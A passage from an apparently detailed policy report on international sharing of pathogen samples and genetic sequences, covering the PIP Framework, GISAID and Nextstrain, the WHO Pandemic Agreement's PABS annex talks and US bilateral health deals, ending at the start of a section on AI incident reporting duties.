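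The agreement's largest omission is genetic sequences. Section 5.2 encourages laboratories in the network to share them but requires no payment for them, and leaves other questions about them to further discussion. Rourke and colleagues warn that a company that can build a virus from a published sequence may not need the sample, and so may never have to sign SMTA 2. A 2019 amendment extended the contract to some indirect uses of the samples, but sequences remained in dispute.

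### What the Framework has delivered

By its fifteenth anniversary, the Framework had raised $350 million from companies and supported 86 countries, according to the WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. Countries have demonstrably received this part of the bargain, mostly as better laboratories, surveillance and drug regulation. The WHO had also signed more than 100 SMTA 2 contracts and secured about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, up to five million antiviral treatments and 250,000 diagnostic kits. The number of contracts is a poor guide to the number of doses because some are with recipients that make no vaccine.

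The WHO has been promised 11% of an unknown quantity of vaccine. Elbe cites a 2009 estimate that factories could make 2.5 billion doses of H5N1 vaccine in the first year of a pandemic. The WHO's share would then be 275 million doses, enough to give one dose to about 3% of the world's present population. Factories may be able to make more now, but no flu pandemic has tested the contracts, and governments could block exports from factories on their territory, as several did with COVID-19 vaccines.

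### Did the bargain restore sharing?

The evidence does not show that the 2011 agreement increased virus sharing. Most countries had never formally stopped sharing, and Indonesia had resumed on a small scale in 2007 and 2008, three years before the agreement. Laboratories shared the 2009 pandemic virus freely while governments were still negotiating. A proper test would compare the number of viruses each country shared per confirmed human case before and after 2011. The WHO's anniversary figures cover money, contracts and products, but not the number of viruses shared.

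Benefit-sharing, however, does little to persuade a government that makes its own vaccines, as China's does. In August 2018 the *New York Times* reported that China had for more than a year declined to send American laboratories samples of H7N9, another dangerous bird flu, despite repeated requests. China could argue that it had complied with Section 5.1, since a country may choose which WHO laboratory receives its material and one of the collaborating centres is now in Beijing.

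The Framework settled the dispute over principle and gave countries like Indonesia a reason to keep sending samples. That may well have prevented further embargoes, though this is hard to prove because only one country had ever declared an embargo.

### The MERS sample, 2012–13

The Framework did not cover the next serious dispute, because the virus was not influenza. In June 2012 Ali Mohamed Zaki, an Egyptian virologist at a private hospital in Jeddah, could not identify the virus that had killed a Saudi patient. He sent a sample to Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam without asking the Saudi health ministry. Fouchier's team identified it as a new coronavirus, later named Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) coronavirus, and Zaki announced it in September on ProMED, an e-mail list for outbreak news. Within days British scientists used the Dutch sequence to identify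 the same virus in a patient from Qatar in a London hospital. Zaki lost his job and went back to Egypt.

Erasmus applied for a patent covering the virus's sequence and possible uses, and required laboratories that wanted the virus to sign a transfer agreement. Ziad Memish, the Saudi deputy health minister, complained that the sample had left the country without permission and blamed the patent for slow progress on diagnostic tests. Chan took up the complaint at the World Health Assembly in May 2013 and told governments that intellectual property must not obstruct public health. Erasmus replied that it sent the virus free to public health and research institutes that asked.

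The claim about delay looks weak, since German and Dutch scientists had published a working test before the end of September 2012. The complaint about consent was stronger. Terms like those in SMTA 1 would have addressed much of it by tracking the sample, crediting Saudi scientists and discouraging the patent. But the shipment that Saudi Arabia objected to also alerted the world to MERS. A rule that made Zaki wait for a permit might have protected Saudi rights but also delayed the warning.

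Brazil's laws on genetic resources hindered foreign access to samples during the Zika epidemic of 2016, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, until the virus reached Puerto Rico and CDC scientists could collect it there. The scientists then no longer needed to negotiate with Brazil.

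## Who controls genetic sequence data

A genetic sequence is much easier to get than a Zika sample from Brazil was, because anyone can copy the file for free, and it can be enough to start developing a vaccine. Two days after Zhang Yongzhen's colleague posted the genome of the COVID-19 virus, the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health used it to settle the design of their vaccine. The United States confirmed its first case a week later. Scientists in Switzerland soon rebuilt the live virus from synthetic DNA, about a week after the DNA arrived.

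A laboratory that can build a virus from its sequence can test whether antibodies recognise it, which Indonesia's H5N1 sequences alone could not show. Countries that supply viruses therefore lose much of their bargaining power once somebody publishes a sequence. Because the PIP Framework did not settle who controls sequences, governments have looked for other ways to control them.

### The Nagoya Protocol and national laws

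The Convention on Biological Diversity requires foreign users of genetic resources to get the supplying country's consent and agree terms with it. The Nagoya Protocol, a supplement that governments adopted in 2010, lists possible terms, such as access fees, royalties and joint ownership of patents. It also requires governments to check that researchers on their territory obtained foreign genetic resources lawfully. In a health emergency, governments may consider the need for quick access but do not have to grant it. By 2025 the protocol had 142 parties, not including the United States.

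Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to sequences, which the biodiversity treaties call digital sequence information. Strobeyko, in *When science meets sovereignty* (2026), reads both treaties as covering only physical samples. Some governments read them more broadly. They can point to the protocol, which covers research on the "genetic and/or biochemical composition" of genetic resources, because studying a virus's sequence is arguably studying its composition. But the convention defines genetic resources as material, which a text file is not, so Strobeyko's reading is probably better.

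A government can avoid this argument by explicitly covering sequences in its own law. Strobeyko cites two counts of such laws. Covington & Burling, a law firm working for the pharmaceutical industry, found at least 100 access and benefit-sharing laws worldwide and judged that 39 applied, or probably applied, to pathogen sequences. Ljungqvist and colleagues found 104 enforceable policies, but only 22 countries with a codified position on pathogen sequences. Much of the difference probably comes from vaguely worded laws, which the law firm counted if they seemed likely to apply.

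Strobeyko examined the laws of 14 countries: Bhutan, Brazil, Cambodia, Colombia, Cuba, India, Kenya, Malawi, Malaysia, Namibia, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa and Uruguay. Cuba's law explicitly names genetic sequence information. Malaysia's covers "any information relating to" genetic resources and microorganisms, which is broad enough to include sequences without mentioning them. In Namibia, a person who accesses a pathogen's sequence without a permit risks a fine of up to 150,000 Namibian dollars, ten years in prison, or both.

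The laws differ most in the stage at which they apply. Countries including Kenya, Peru and South Africa require consent and negotiated terms before anyone uses a sequence. India requires foreigners to get approval from its National Biodiversity Authority but has a simpler registration process for Indian researchers. Brazil charges companies 1% of net revenue, or 0.1% for small firms, when they sell a product based on Brazilian genetic material or sequences. Australia, Japan and the European Union do not regulate access to pathogen sequences.

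Charging at the point of sale is much less likely to delay a warning than requiring consent for access. It is also easier to enforce. A government cannot see someone abroad downloading a file, but it can check a company's paperwork when the company applies there for a patent or for approval to sell a drug. A consent rule mainly constrains scientists in the country that imposes it, and they decide whether to upload the sequence.

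### Have these laws delayed anything?

Seasonal flu is the obvious place to look for delays because the PIP Framework's contracts do not cover it. The WHO also recommends vaccine strains only twice a year, so a virus that arrives a few weeks late can miss the decision. In 2019, the World Health Assembly asked the WHO to identify instances in which the sharing of flu viruses had been hindered. The request is evidence that governments were concerned, but it does not show how often national laws were responsible or how long the delays lasted.

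Strobeyko cites reports from some users in the European Union that each negotiation for access to genetic resources cost them between €500 and €10,000, took up to 500 hours of staff time and lasted up to three years. A flu sample would be useless after a three-year negotiation. But the figures are self-reported, cover genetic resources of every kind, and give the worst cases without showing how common they are. They also concern physical material, so they are weak evidence about sequences.

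A better test would compare the time between collecting a sample and publishing its sequence in countries with and without such laws. It would need to account for shortages of staff and machines, which often slow laboratories regardless of the law. Emergency exceptions might also reduce any delay the laws cause. Uruguay offers a simplified permit during public health emergencies, but Strobeyko finds such exceptions rare, and an ordinary flu season would hardly count as an emergency. The case against consent rules therefore relies on a plausible mechanism and on evidence from permits for other things.

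### The Cali Fund

In November 2024 the parties to the biodiversity convention met in Cali, Colombia, and agreed on a way to collect money for the use of genetic sequences without negotiating each time. The resulting Cali Fund was meant to close a loophole that let companies use online databases with few rules on access, according to Carbon Brief's *Cali Fund aiming to raise billions for nature receives first donation*. The fund opened in February 2025.

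A company that benefits directly or indirectly from sequences should pay 1% of its profits or 0.1% of its revenue. According to Strobeyko, this applies to companies that exceed two of three limits: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. A drug company with revenue of $10 billion could pay $10 million under the revenue rate. At least half the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities. Because the rates apply to the whole company, nobody has to trace each product to the sequences it came from, which would be technically impossible given the volume of data.

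Payment to the fund is voluntary. By 20 October 2026 it had collected US$7,085 from three companies, two British and one Belgian, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The fund's designers had mentioned $1 billion a year. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French research institute, said a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. The drug industry's international federation objected that the fund overlaps with existing laws and rests on wrong assumptions about how companies use sequences to find medicines.

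One of the industry's complaints is reasonable. A company that pays into the Cali fund receives a certificate, but no country has to accept it, so the company could still owe money to Brazil, for example. The convention's next conference, in Yerevan in October 2026, left this unsettled in its president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. The draft leaves national access laws unaffected and calls for more work on the certificates. It keeps the rates, sets up a working group, and lets the fund pay out money before the 2028 conference only if the fund reaches $150 million, more than 21,000 times what it had collected. Governments approved all the major texts in Yerevan, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

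Supplying countries are not satisfied either. Third World Network (2026) reported that in August 2026 the 54 countries of the African Group and a group of 20 countries rich in biodiversity called for the convention's parties to review the fund's founding agreements with United Nations bodies. Even a full fund would do little for a health minister in Supari's position, because the money is for protecting nature, and a country that publishes a dangerous virus's sequence gets no vaccine in return.

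### Two ways to run a database

Databases have had more influence than treaties over who sees a sequence. Most scientists choose between the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration (INSDC), which links the American GenBank with databases in Britain and Japan, and GISAID, which a non-profit foundation runs. In 1996, during the Human Genome Project, leading geneticists agreed that laboratories should release sequences publicly within 24 hours, and the INSDC follows that principle. GISAID started in 2008, when many scientists feared that rivals would use openly shared sequences at their expense.

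| | GISAID | INSDC |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting | Laboratories upload sequences and keep their rights in them | Laboratories upload sequences without restrictions on use |
| Getting access | Users register their name and institution and accept an access agreement | Anyone can download anonymously |
| Using the data | Users must credit the submitters, collaborate with them and not pass the data on | No conditions, though scientific custom calls for credit |
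| Breaking the rules | GISAID can suspend or end access | There is no access agreement to break |
| Users | Tens of thousands | More than 10 million |
| Contents | Over 17 million COVID-19 virus genomes in one dataset | 228 million annotated sequences in 2022, from all forms of life |

The INSDC's total includes plants, animals and bacteria, so the last row does not show which database is more useful in an outbreak. Think Global Health, a health policy website, calls GISAID the largest database of viral sequences.

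GISAID's rules closely address Indonesia's complaint that foreign scientists used its viruses without asking. A laboratory in a poorer country may take months to write up its findings, and a better-staffed team abroad could download the sequence and publish first. GISAID's agreement requires the foreign team to name the laboratory and work with it, and the laboratory can see who has an account. Strobeyko finds that these terms have particularly attracted laboratories in low- and middle-income countries. Supari, who would not send samples to the WHO's network, considered GISAID's mechanism "fair and transparent", according to EncycloReader, which copies Wikipedia articles.

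Submitters to GISAID accepted an agreement that offers them credit and collaboration but no money or vaccines. This suggests that many scientists who hold sequences care more about recognition than about the benefits their governments bargain for. It could also mean that GISAID attracted scientists willing to accept these terms, while governments that wanted more withheld their sequences.

Think Global Health criticises the open databases for their lack of governance and points out that the governments that run them could cut their funding or block access in a political dispute. In June 2020 the US National Institutes of Health removed early sequence data from Wuhan from its open archive at the request of the Chinese researchers who had submitted them. A year later Jesse Bloom, an American virologist, reported that he had recovered some of the data from copies stored elsewhere.

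### GISAID cuts off Nextstrain

Nextstrain is a public website that draws family trees of viruses, which scientists use to spot new variants. From January 2020 GISAID gave it a regularly updated file of COVID-19 sequences. On 1 October 2025 GISAID stopped the updates, saying that its "resources are limited" and that few people were downloading a data package that Nextstrain prepared for GISAID. Nextstrain's founders, Bedford and Neher (2025), object in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* that the package was a by-product and that the file's main purpose was to keep the public trees up to date. The page with the trees had more than 36,000 visitors in the seven months before the cut-off, according to Nextstrain (2025).

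GISAID ended similar feeds to other groups and defended four of these decisions in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026). It said that one scientist had shared login details with people who had not accepted its terms, and that a dashboard had kept collecting data without keeping its own pages up to date. It added that all four recipients kept their ordinary access.

The developer of a third dashboard had promised to show only summaries. In a letter to the developer, GISAID (2026) argued that the site let anonymous visitors see every difference between each virus and a standard reference genome, and that anyone could use those differences to rebuild the sequences. The developer denied that bulk download had ever been possible. GISAID is right that a complete list of differences is equivalent to the sequence, and it had good reason to object because it had promised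 submitters it would know who used their data.

This defence does not apply to Nextstrain, which GISAID did not accuse of breaking its terms. GISAID offered to run Nextstrain's software and send back the finished trees. Bedford and Neher thought this would not work because they change the software continuously, and they wanted to keep their analyses separate from other people's. GISAID says the developer accepted its offer but never followed up.

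By February 2026 the feed had not returned, and Bedford and Neher (2026) assumed in *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* that it never would. Nextstrain still publishes weekly trees from the open databases, but those databases cover the world unevenly because many countries submit mainly to GISAID. Registered users can still consult GISAID's data directly, so the closures affect the automated tools that let many scientists watch for variants at the same time. Bedford and Neher say that the closures harm surveillance, though visitor numbers do not measure how many variants scientists missed or found late.

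No government ordered GISAID to end Nextstrain's data feed. Countries had accepted GISAID's restrictions as protection for their scientists, but those restrictions also prevented Nextstrain from getting the data in bulk from anyone else. On the day GISAID ended the feed, the WHO happened to publish *Attributes and principles of genomic data-sharing platforms supporting surveillance of pathogens* (2025), which sets out how such databases should operate. Scientists and donors can use this guidance to press for better practice, but GISAID does not have to follow it.

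Scientists have also built an alternative. Pathoplexus (2026), an open-source database, lets submitters restrict others' use of their sequences for up to a year before the sequences become fully open. By September 2026 it covered 15 types of virus, including those behind Ebola, mpox and measles, but not those behind influenza or COVID-19.

### PathGen

GISAID's offer to Nextstrain was a form of analysis at source, in which the holder keeps the data and shares only results or warnings. PathGen, a project based at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, applies the idea to countries. It combines pathogen sequences with patient, population, climate and travel data, and uses AI to produce advice such as where to send vaccines or when to change a treatment. Each country keeps control of its raw data, and the platform shares only the analysis, according to Duke-NUS's *Asia PGI and partners unveil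 preview of PathGen* (2025).

The Gates Foundation and two Singaporean philanthropic organisations fund the work, and Amazon's cloud business supplies some of the technology. Partners from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam took part in the first public preview, in December 2025. Suci Melati Wulandari, who leads the work with member countries, told Li in an interview in *No country is alone here* that Indonesia's refusal to share H5N1 samples was one reason for the design.

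PathGen has so far worked only in a demonstration. At the preview, its makers planned pilots from early 2026 and a gradual roll-out through 2027. In the later interview, Michael Barber, the technical lead, described the current version as "pre-alpha", or not yet ready for outside testing, and Wulandari said pilots were still to come. Its first use is for tuberculosis, a sensible choice because a country can learn from its own sequences which drugs will work. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and is already present throughout the region, so this use will not show whether PathGen can get a warning about a new virus across a border in time.

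PathGen's design will be harder to apply to a new virus. To tell whether an infection in Thailand came from Vietnam, scientists have to compare the two genomes closely. If PathGen sends only a general conclusion, Thai scientists cannot make the comparison or check the Vietnamese analysis. But sending every mutation would in effect send the sequence, as GISAID argued about the third dashboard. A platform could send a few distinctive mutations, which might be enough to recognise a known variant but not to design a vaccine against a new one. Barber hopes PathGen will eventually lead countries to share the sequences they have held back for years.

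## The unfinished pandemic annex and the US bilateral health deals

Countries join PathGen one at a time, while the WHO's members are still trying to write a single set of rules for sharing every pathogen that could cause a pandemic. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but postponed its most disputed part, the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) annex. Governments cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect. The United States has left the WHO and offers individual countries its own terms for sharing pathogens, with health aid attached.

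### What Article 12 promises

Article 12 of the agreement (The World and Japan Database, 2025) recognises states' sovereign right over their biological resources, as Indonesia had wanted. It commits governments to share samples and sequences rapidly and, "on an equal footing", to share the benefits fairly. Most of the later argument has been about that phrase. Developing countries take it to mean that anyone who receives a pathogen must accept a duty to share benefits. The European Union's proposals are based on a looser reading, in which the system as a whole must deliver both pathogen sharing and benefit sharing.

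The only firm numbers apply in a pandemic emergency, the WHO's highest alarm under the 2024 amendments to the IHR. Each participating manufacturer would then give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests as it makes them. It would have to donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility. A factory making 50 million doses a month would donate at least five million and aim to offer another five million at affordable prices. The PIP Framework is weaker, since a flu vaccine maker can satisfy its contract without donating anything.

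A manufacturer counts as "participating" only if it signs a contract with the WHO, and Article 12 does not itself oblige any company to sign. If the companies that signed made half the world's vaccine, the WHO would get about 10% of the total, half of it free. How many sign will depend on what a company loses by staying out, which is why negotiators have argued so long about access.

Article 12 is vaguer about outbreaks that the WHO has declared an international emergency but not a pandemic. For these, the annex must include "options" for access to products, but Article 12 sets no percentage. The annex must also provide for traceability and open access to data, which are hard to combine because a database that allows anonymous downloads cannot trace its users. All parts of the system must start at the same time, so that rich countries cannot get the pathogens first and negotiate the benefits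 later.

### The missed deadline

Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex for the World Health Assembly of May 2026. In December 2025 more than 80 developing countries proposed standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable benefit-sharing from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries objected to full contracts for every user from the earliest stage of research. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing for a German political foundation, reports their argument that rigid rules could slow research, burden small companies and encourage people to get pathogens elsewhere.

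On 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave the negotiators another year. Its decision added "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO" to their task, which makes it harder for richer countries to settle for voluntary promises. Governments still disagree about whether the annex should contain complete contracts or only minimum terms as a starting point for the WHO's negotiations with each manufacturer.

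### Two designs

In July 2026 South Africa presented a design on behalf of the Africa Group, and Spain presented one on behalf of the European Union. Both would use a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories and give each sample a unique persistent identifier, a code that stays with the sample and any sequence derived from it. The designs differ on who keeps the data and when users must promise something in return.

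The Africa Group set out its plan in *The Federated Model* (2026). A national laboratory that found a new virus could send a sample to a reference laboratory abroad, which would first have to accept a transfer agreement. Scientists there could sequence the virus, but the sequence would go into a "node", a database chosen by the supplying country. The WHO would run only a catalogue of what each node holds. A scientist elsewhere would register once, accept a data access agreement and send an analysis program to the node, which would run it and return the results. Manufacturers would also sign a contract with the WHO for the 20%. Nobody could download raw sequences, even in an emergency. *Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system* (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for Third World Network, describes a softer rule under which the supplying country could permit downloads,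 but the written proposal has no such exception.

The European design would leave countries free to keep sharing pathogens through the many channels they already use. Under the *PABS Hybrid Model* (2026), a country that shares through the WHO system chooses a green, orange or red setting. On green, recipients get the material with no benefit-sharing conditions. On orange, they promise to sign a contract later, and on red, they must sign one before they get the material. Physical samples need a binding shipping agreement covering matters such as safety, even on green. Sequences could go to open databases or to ones that register their users, as GISAID does.

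| | Federated Model (Africa Group) | Hybrid Model (European Union) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical samples | Move through the WHO's laboratory network under a standard transfer agreement | Move through the same network under a shipping agreement; countries may also share outside it |
| Raw sequences | Stay in a database that the supplying country chooses | Go to WHO-recognised databases, open or registered |
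| Downloads | None; users send their analysis to the data | Allowed, and anonymous from open databases |
| When benefit-sharing duties bind | Before access; manufacturers also sign a WHO contract | Before access, later or not at all, as the supplying country chooses |
| Identifiers | Link each sample to its sequence and to every logged query and result | Link each sample to its sequence and later transfers, but open databases do not record users' names |

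### Can a country keep the only copy?

Developing countries' insistence on contracts goes back to COVID-19. Caribbean governments told the July session that small island states had been among the last to get vaccines, even though pathogens and sequences had been shared promptly, because they could not pay as much as others. If the supplying country held the only copy of a sequence, it would keep the bargaining power it now loses when somebody publishes the sequence. The Africa Group adds that this would also stop automated systems from harvesting the data in bulk.

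The ban on downloads would protect sequences less than the Africa Group hopes. The results that may leave a node include alignments, which set sequences side by side, letter by letter, and variant calls, which list where a virus differs from a reference sequence. A user could often rebuild the sequence from either, so the nodes would have the same problem as PathGen. A vaccine maker also needs the exact sequence of at least one gene, and the Africa Group does not explain how a company would design a vaccine without it.

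The virus also crosses borders, as MERS and Omicron did. Once a second country has a case, its scientists can sequence the virus and publish the result. In November, Pakistan's delegate, speaking for the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, answered this objection by saying that availability somewhere "is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That is a fair point about trust between governments, but a company that wants to avoid a contract needs only one copy of the sequence.

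The Africa Group responds to worries about speed by saying that queries would take about 5 to 30 minutes, and that the European Genomic Data Infrastructure already runs such a system across 22 countries. But that project was built for human genomes, which researchers study over months. The time estimate also leaves out how long a scientist needs to get a program working on somebody else's computers. In an emergency, the system would speed up authorisation "with COP approval", meaning the approval of the conference of all the treaty's members. Requiring this approval seems unlikely to save time unless the members gave it in advance.

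### What the European design leaves open

The EU asks governments to compare its design with the present patchwork rather than with an ideal system that companies might refuse to join. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes an interview in which Alexandra Finch, who works for a panel that campaigns for stronger pandemic treaties, made a similar argument. She said that scientists used a range of databases during recent Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks, and that a hybrid system best fits that practice. She also said the system would need enforceable benefit-sharing duties and identifiers that trace how people use the data.

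Critics say the proposal lacks enforceable duties. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan object that a company could take green-light material without taking on any obligations. Under the orange light, users would have no deadline for signing the contract they promised to sign, and no penalty for failing to do so. The EU's own 2014 regulation on genetic resources, which they see as the proposal's model, does set a time limit. Databases that allow anonymous access would also leave the WHO to find and pursue thousands of unknown users.

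The supplying country's free choice may matter less than it appears. If a virus is circulating in five countries and one of them chooses green, companies will get it there and won't need to sign any contracts the other four insist on. The Africa Group wrote identical access rules for every node to prevent this.

Knowledge Ecology International, a campaign group on medicines and patents, proposes separating benefits from access. Pathogens and data would circulate widely, and governments would require any manufacturer that wants to register or sell pandemic products to show a binding agreement with the WHO. As with Brazil's charge on sales, scientists would not have to wait for access. This is probably the best of the three ideas for public health. But the countries where companies earn most of their money would have to legislate, and the United States, the largest drug market, is outside the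 WHO. Supplying countries would also have to give up control of their sequences and trust richer governments to pass the laws.

### The September and November sessions

In September the negotiators discussed what a country should do when it detects a dangerous pathogen. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that they roughly agreed on the order of steps: the country assesses the risk, notifies the WHO, makes the sample and its genetic sequence available through designated institutions, and attaches identifiers. Governments did not agree on whether any of these steps would be legally required.

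Many countries, most of them rich, wanted a duty to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The IHR already require countries to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. The new duty would also cover a virus that scientists found in a remote cave, even if it had infected nobody. According to Ramakrishnan's sources, the EU wants to stop countries from keeping quiet about such finds on the ground that there is no active risk. Opponents want to assess the risk first and notify only if the assessment warrants it.

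One delegate from a developing country said that countries could not accept obligations to share samples and sequences while richer ones refused contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. Another delegate said that some rich countries wanted access to pathogens that might cause a lesser emergency, but would not promise any products during one. These accounts are anonymous, come from one side, and were passed on by an advocacy group that sympathises with it, but they fit the public positions. *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), from the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up, proposed in April that countries' obligations should start only once enough manufacturers have joined.

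In July, Tedros said that many members thought they could finish in 2026. The November session ended without agreement, although its Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Further rounds will follow in January, February and March. Governments have committed to finishing in time for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

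### The American terms

The U.S. State Department's *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025) announced that the United States would negotiate health aid country by country. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that the strategy would "stop outbreaks before they reach our shores" and directly benefit Americans. Kenya signed the first agreement in December 2025, and by 8 October 2026 the United States had 36, most of them in Africa. They include more than $16.1 billion from the United States and more than $11.1 billion that the partner governments have promised to spend.

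Two model documents set out what the United States wanted in return for funding. Under the U.S. Government's *Template MoU*, a memorandum of understanding that covers five years of funding, the partner country also plans to sign a specimen agreement meant to last 25 years. The partner would send the United States physical specimens and genetic sequences of any pathogen with epidemic potential within five days of detecting it. Under the U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025), the five days start only when the United States requests the material, which is easier on the supplying country.

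At least nine African countries have signed agreements to send the United States specimens and health data within five days of a request, according to Zimba (2026), in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal*, an Associated Press report. The United States may pass both to as many as ten American non-governmental organisations to develop tests and treatments. The supplying country may buy the resulting treatments if funds are available and the United States has already met its own needs. Unlike Article 12, the agreements reserve no share of production and promise no donation. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group that has sued the State Department for records of the deals, reviewed seven specimen agreements and found few changes to the template's terms on benefits. The agreements did differ on credit in publications and on whether the United States must tell countries when it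 passes their specimens on.

There is a case for the American approach. Countries benefit from the aid whether or not there is a pandemic. The sum is far more than the PIP Framework has raised, though part of it replaces aid that countries used to get without promising specimens. The five-day deadline for samples is also firmer than any in Article 12. Some agreements cover outbreak alerts as well. Honduras aims to detect outbreaks within seven days and notify the United States within one more day, according to Scoop's *Forging Health Partnerships Under The Trump Administration's America First Global Health Strategy*.

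The American terms are hard to reconcile with the Federated Model. Under the model specimen agreement, a country may, at Washington's request, post its sequences in a public database, where anybody could copy them. The Africa Group would let only recognised hosts hold sequences, and those hosts could not allow downloads. A country that signed both could not comply with them. The African countries that have signed specimen agreements have already accepted that copies will leave the country. The EU's design would accommodate the American deals because it leaves bilateral arrangements alone.

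### Zimbabwe, Ghana, Kenya and Zambia

Zimbabwe rejected the deal in February 2026, partly because of its clauses on data and specimens. Nick Mangwana, a government spokesman, said the country would supply raw materials for science "without any assurance that the end products would be accessible to our people". Supari had made nearly the same complaint about flu vaccines. In September the United States announced that it had ended all health assistance to Zimbabwe. That month it also said it would phase out its HIV funding in Namibia, which had reportedly rejected some of the same clauses, but neither government publicly linked the phase-out to the clauses.

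Ghana also withdrew from its negotiations over data and specimens, according to the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. Ghana was not on the State Department's October list of signatories.

Kenya signed the main agreement but, according to its government, no specimen agreement. Officials said they would share outbreak data on request if Kenyan regulators approved and the data came from US-supported work, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*. Opponents challenged the main agreement in court over the privacy of patients' data, an objection that a better offer of vaccines would not have met. The case had stalled the agreement by mid-2026, the Center for Global Development found, although planning for it continued.

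Zambia held out longer. An early draft of its agreement included the 25-year specimen commitment, according to Medical Brief, a South African news service. Talks also reportedly stalled over American access to Zambian mines. Two days before the signing on 8 October, Roma Chilengi, the health minister, announced that the agreement had "no reference to any specimen sharing conditions" and that negotiators had removed the clauses on individuals' health data.

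The State Department's press release, which allAfrica's *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership* (2026) carries, does not mention specimens, so it neither confirms nor contradicts him. It describes support for electronic medical records and for data systems that track HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and outbreaks. The two governments also gave different totals, $3.6 billion from Chilengi and $2.49 billion from Washington, though both put the American share at about $1.5 billion. The claim that the clauses were removed therefore rests on the minister's word. He had a political reason to stress their removal, but he would also have been easy to contradict. The template puts the specimen terms in a separate agreement, so Zambia could still sign one later.

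### Refusing to share and refusing the terms

None of these four governments announced that it would stop sharing pathogens. Kenya offered to share on conditions, and Zambia signed after the United States, according to Chilengi, dropped the clauses. All four belong to the Africa Group, which was proposing in Geneva that every member make its sequences available for analysis under binding rules. They disagreed with the United States mainly about what they would get in return, who else would receive the material, and which patients' records would leave the country. If a government refuses a deal because of its terms, better terms can bring it back.

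Pressure had mixed results. Rourke and colleagues argued that poorer countries would not give up samples under threat, and Zimbabwe fits that prediction, since it lost its aid and the United States got no specimens. But dozens of other governments signed, some perhaps because they could not risk losing HIV drugs. No major outbreak has yet tested whether the governments that promised specimens within five days will send them.

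The reason for a refusal makes little difference to a laboratory waiting for a sample. Indonesia also said that it objected only to the terms, but its embargo left foreign laboratories short of virus samples. Alerts are better protected than samples, because Zimbabwe and Ghana must notify the WHO of outbreaks whatever they think of the American contract, and neither objected to that duty.

The Africa Group's ban on downloads, which would apply even in a declared emergency, is harder to classify. It is a condition of access, as the Africa Group says, but a foreign scientist who needed the whole sequence would be no better off than if the country had refused to share it.

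## AI incident reporting duties and the Medicare portal case

The IHR require governments to report outbreaks, but governments have accepted no similar duty for AI incidents. No treaty obliges a state to warn another that an AI system built on its territory has broken into a foreign network or helped somebody make a weapon. Existing duties fall on companies, under national or state laws, and a company normally reports to an authority in the jurisdiction that passed the law.

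### Is there any duty between governments?

The closest thing to an international duty to report AI incidents is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which asks governments to exchange information, as appropriate, about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no deadline and lists no events that governments must report. Few developing countries helped negotiate it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that eleven countries from outside the Council took part, none of them in Africa or in South or Southeast Asia.

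A stricter rule is possible, and one already exists for nuclear accidents. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country where a serious accident happens to immediately notify the states that the accident may physically affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Neighbours can also detect an accident themselves, as Sweden did in 1986 when its instruments picked up the radiation before Moscow admitted anything. The victim of a break-in by an AI agent may not notice it, so the case for a duty to notify is, if anything, stronger for AI incidents.

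A lawyer could try to derive a duty to report AI incidents from older law. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors because it must have known about mines in its waters and had not warned approaching ships. By analogy, a government that knows a company on its soil has endangered another country's systems should warn that country. The argument is untested for AI. It would also bind only the government, and only once it knew, so it would help little when the company has told nobody. The IHR would apply to an outbreak that somebody caused with an AI system's help, but because of the disease, not the AI.

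The voluntary schemes do not fill the gap yet. The OECD has given governments a common reporting form, but nobody has to fill it in. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, covers measures inside companies. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may find incidents that a company missed, but none of these steps alerts other countries.

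Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. His office listed the disclosure of risks and incidents among the compact's subjects. Its value as a warning system will depend on who has to disclose what to whom, and how fast.

### What companies must report

The main laws differ in whom they cover and how long they allow.

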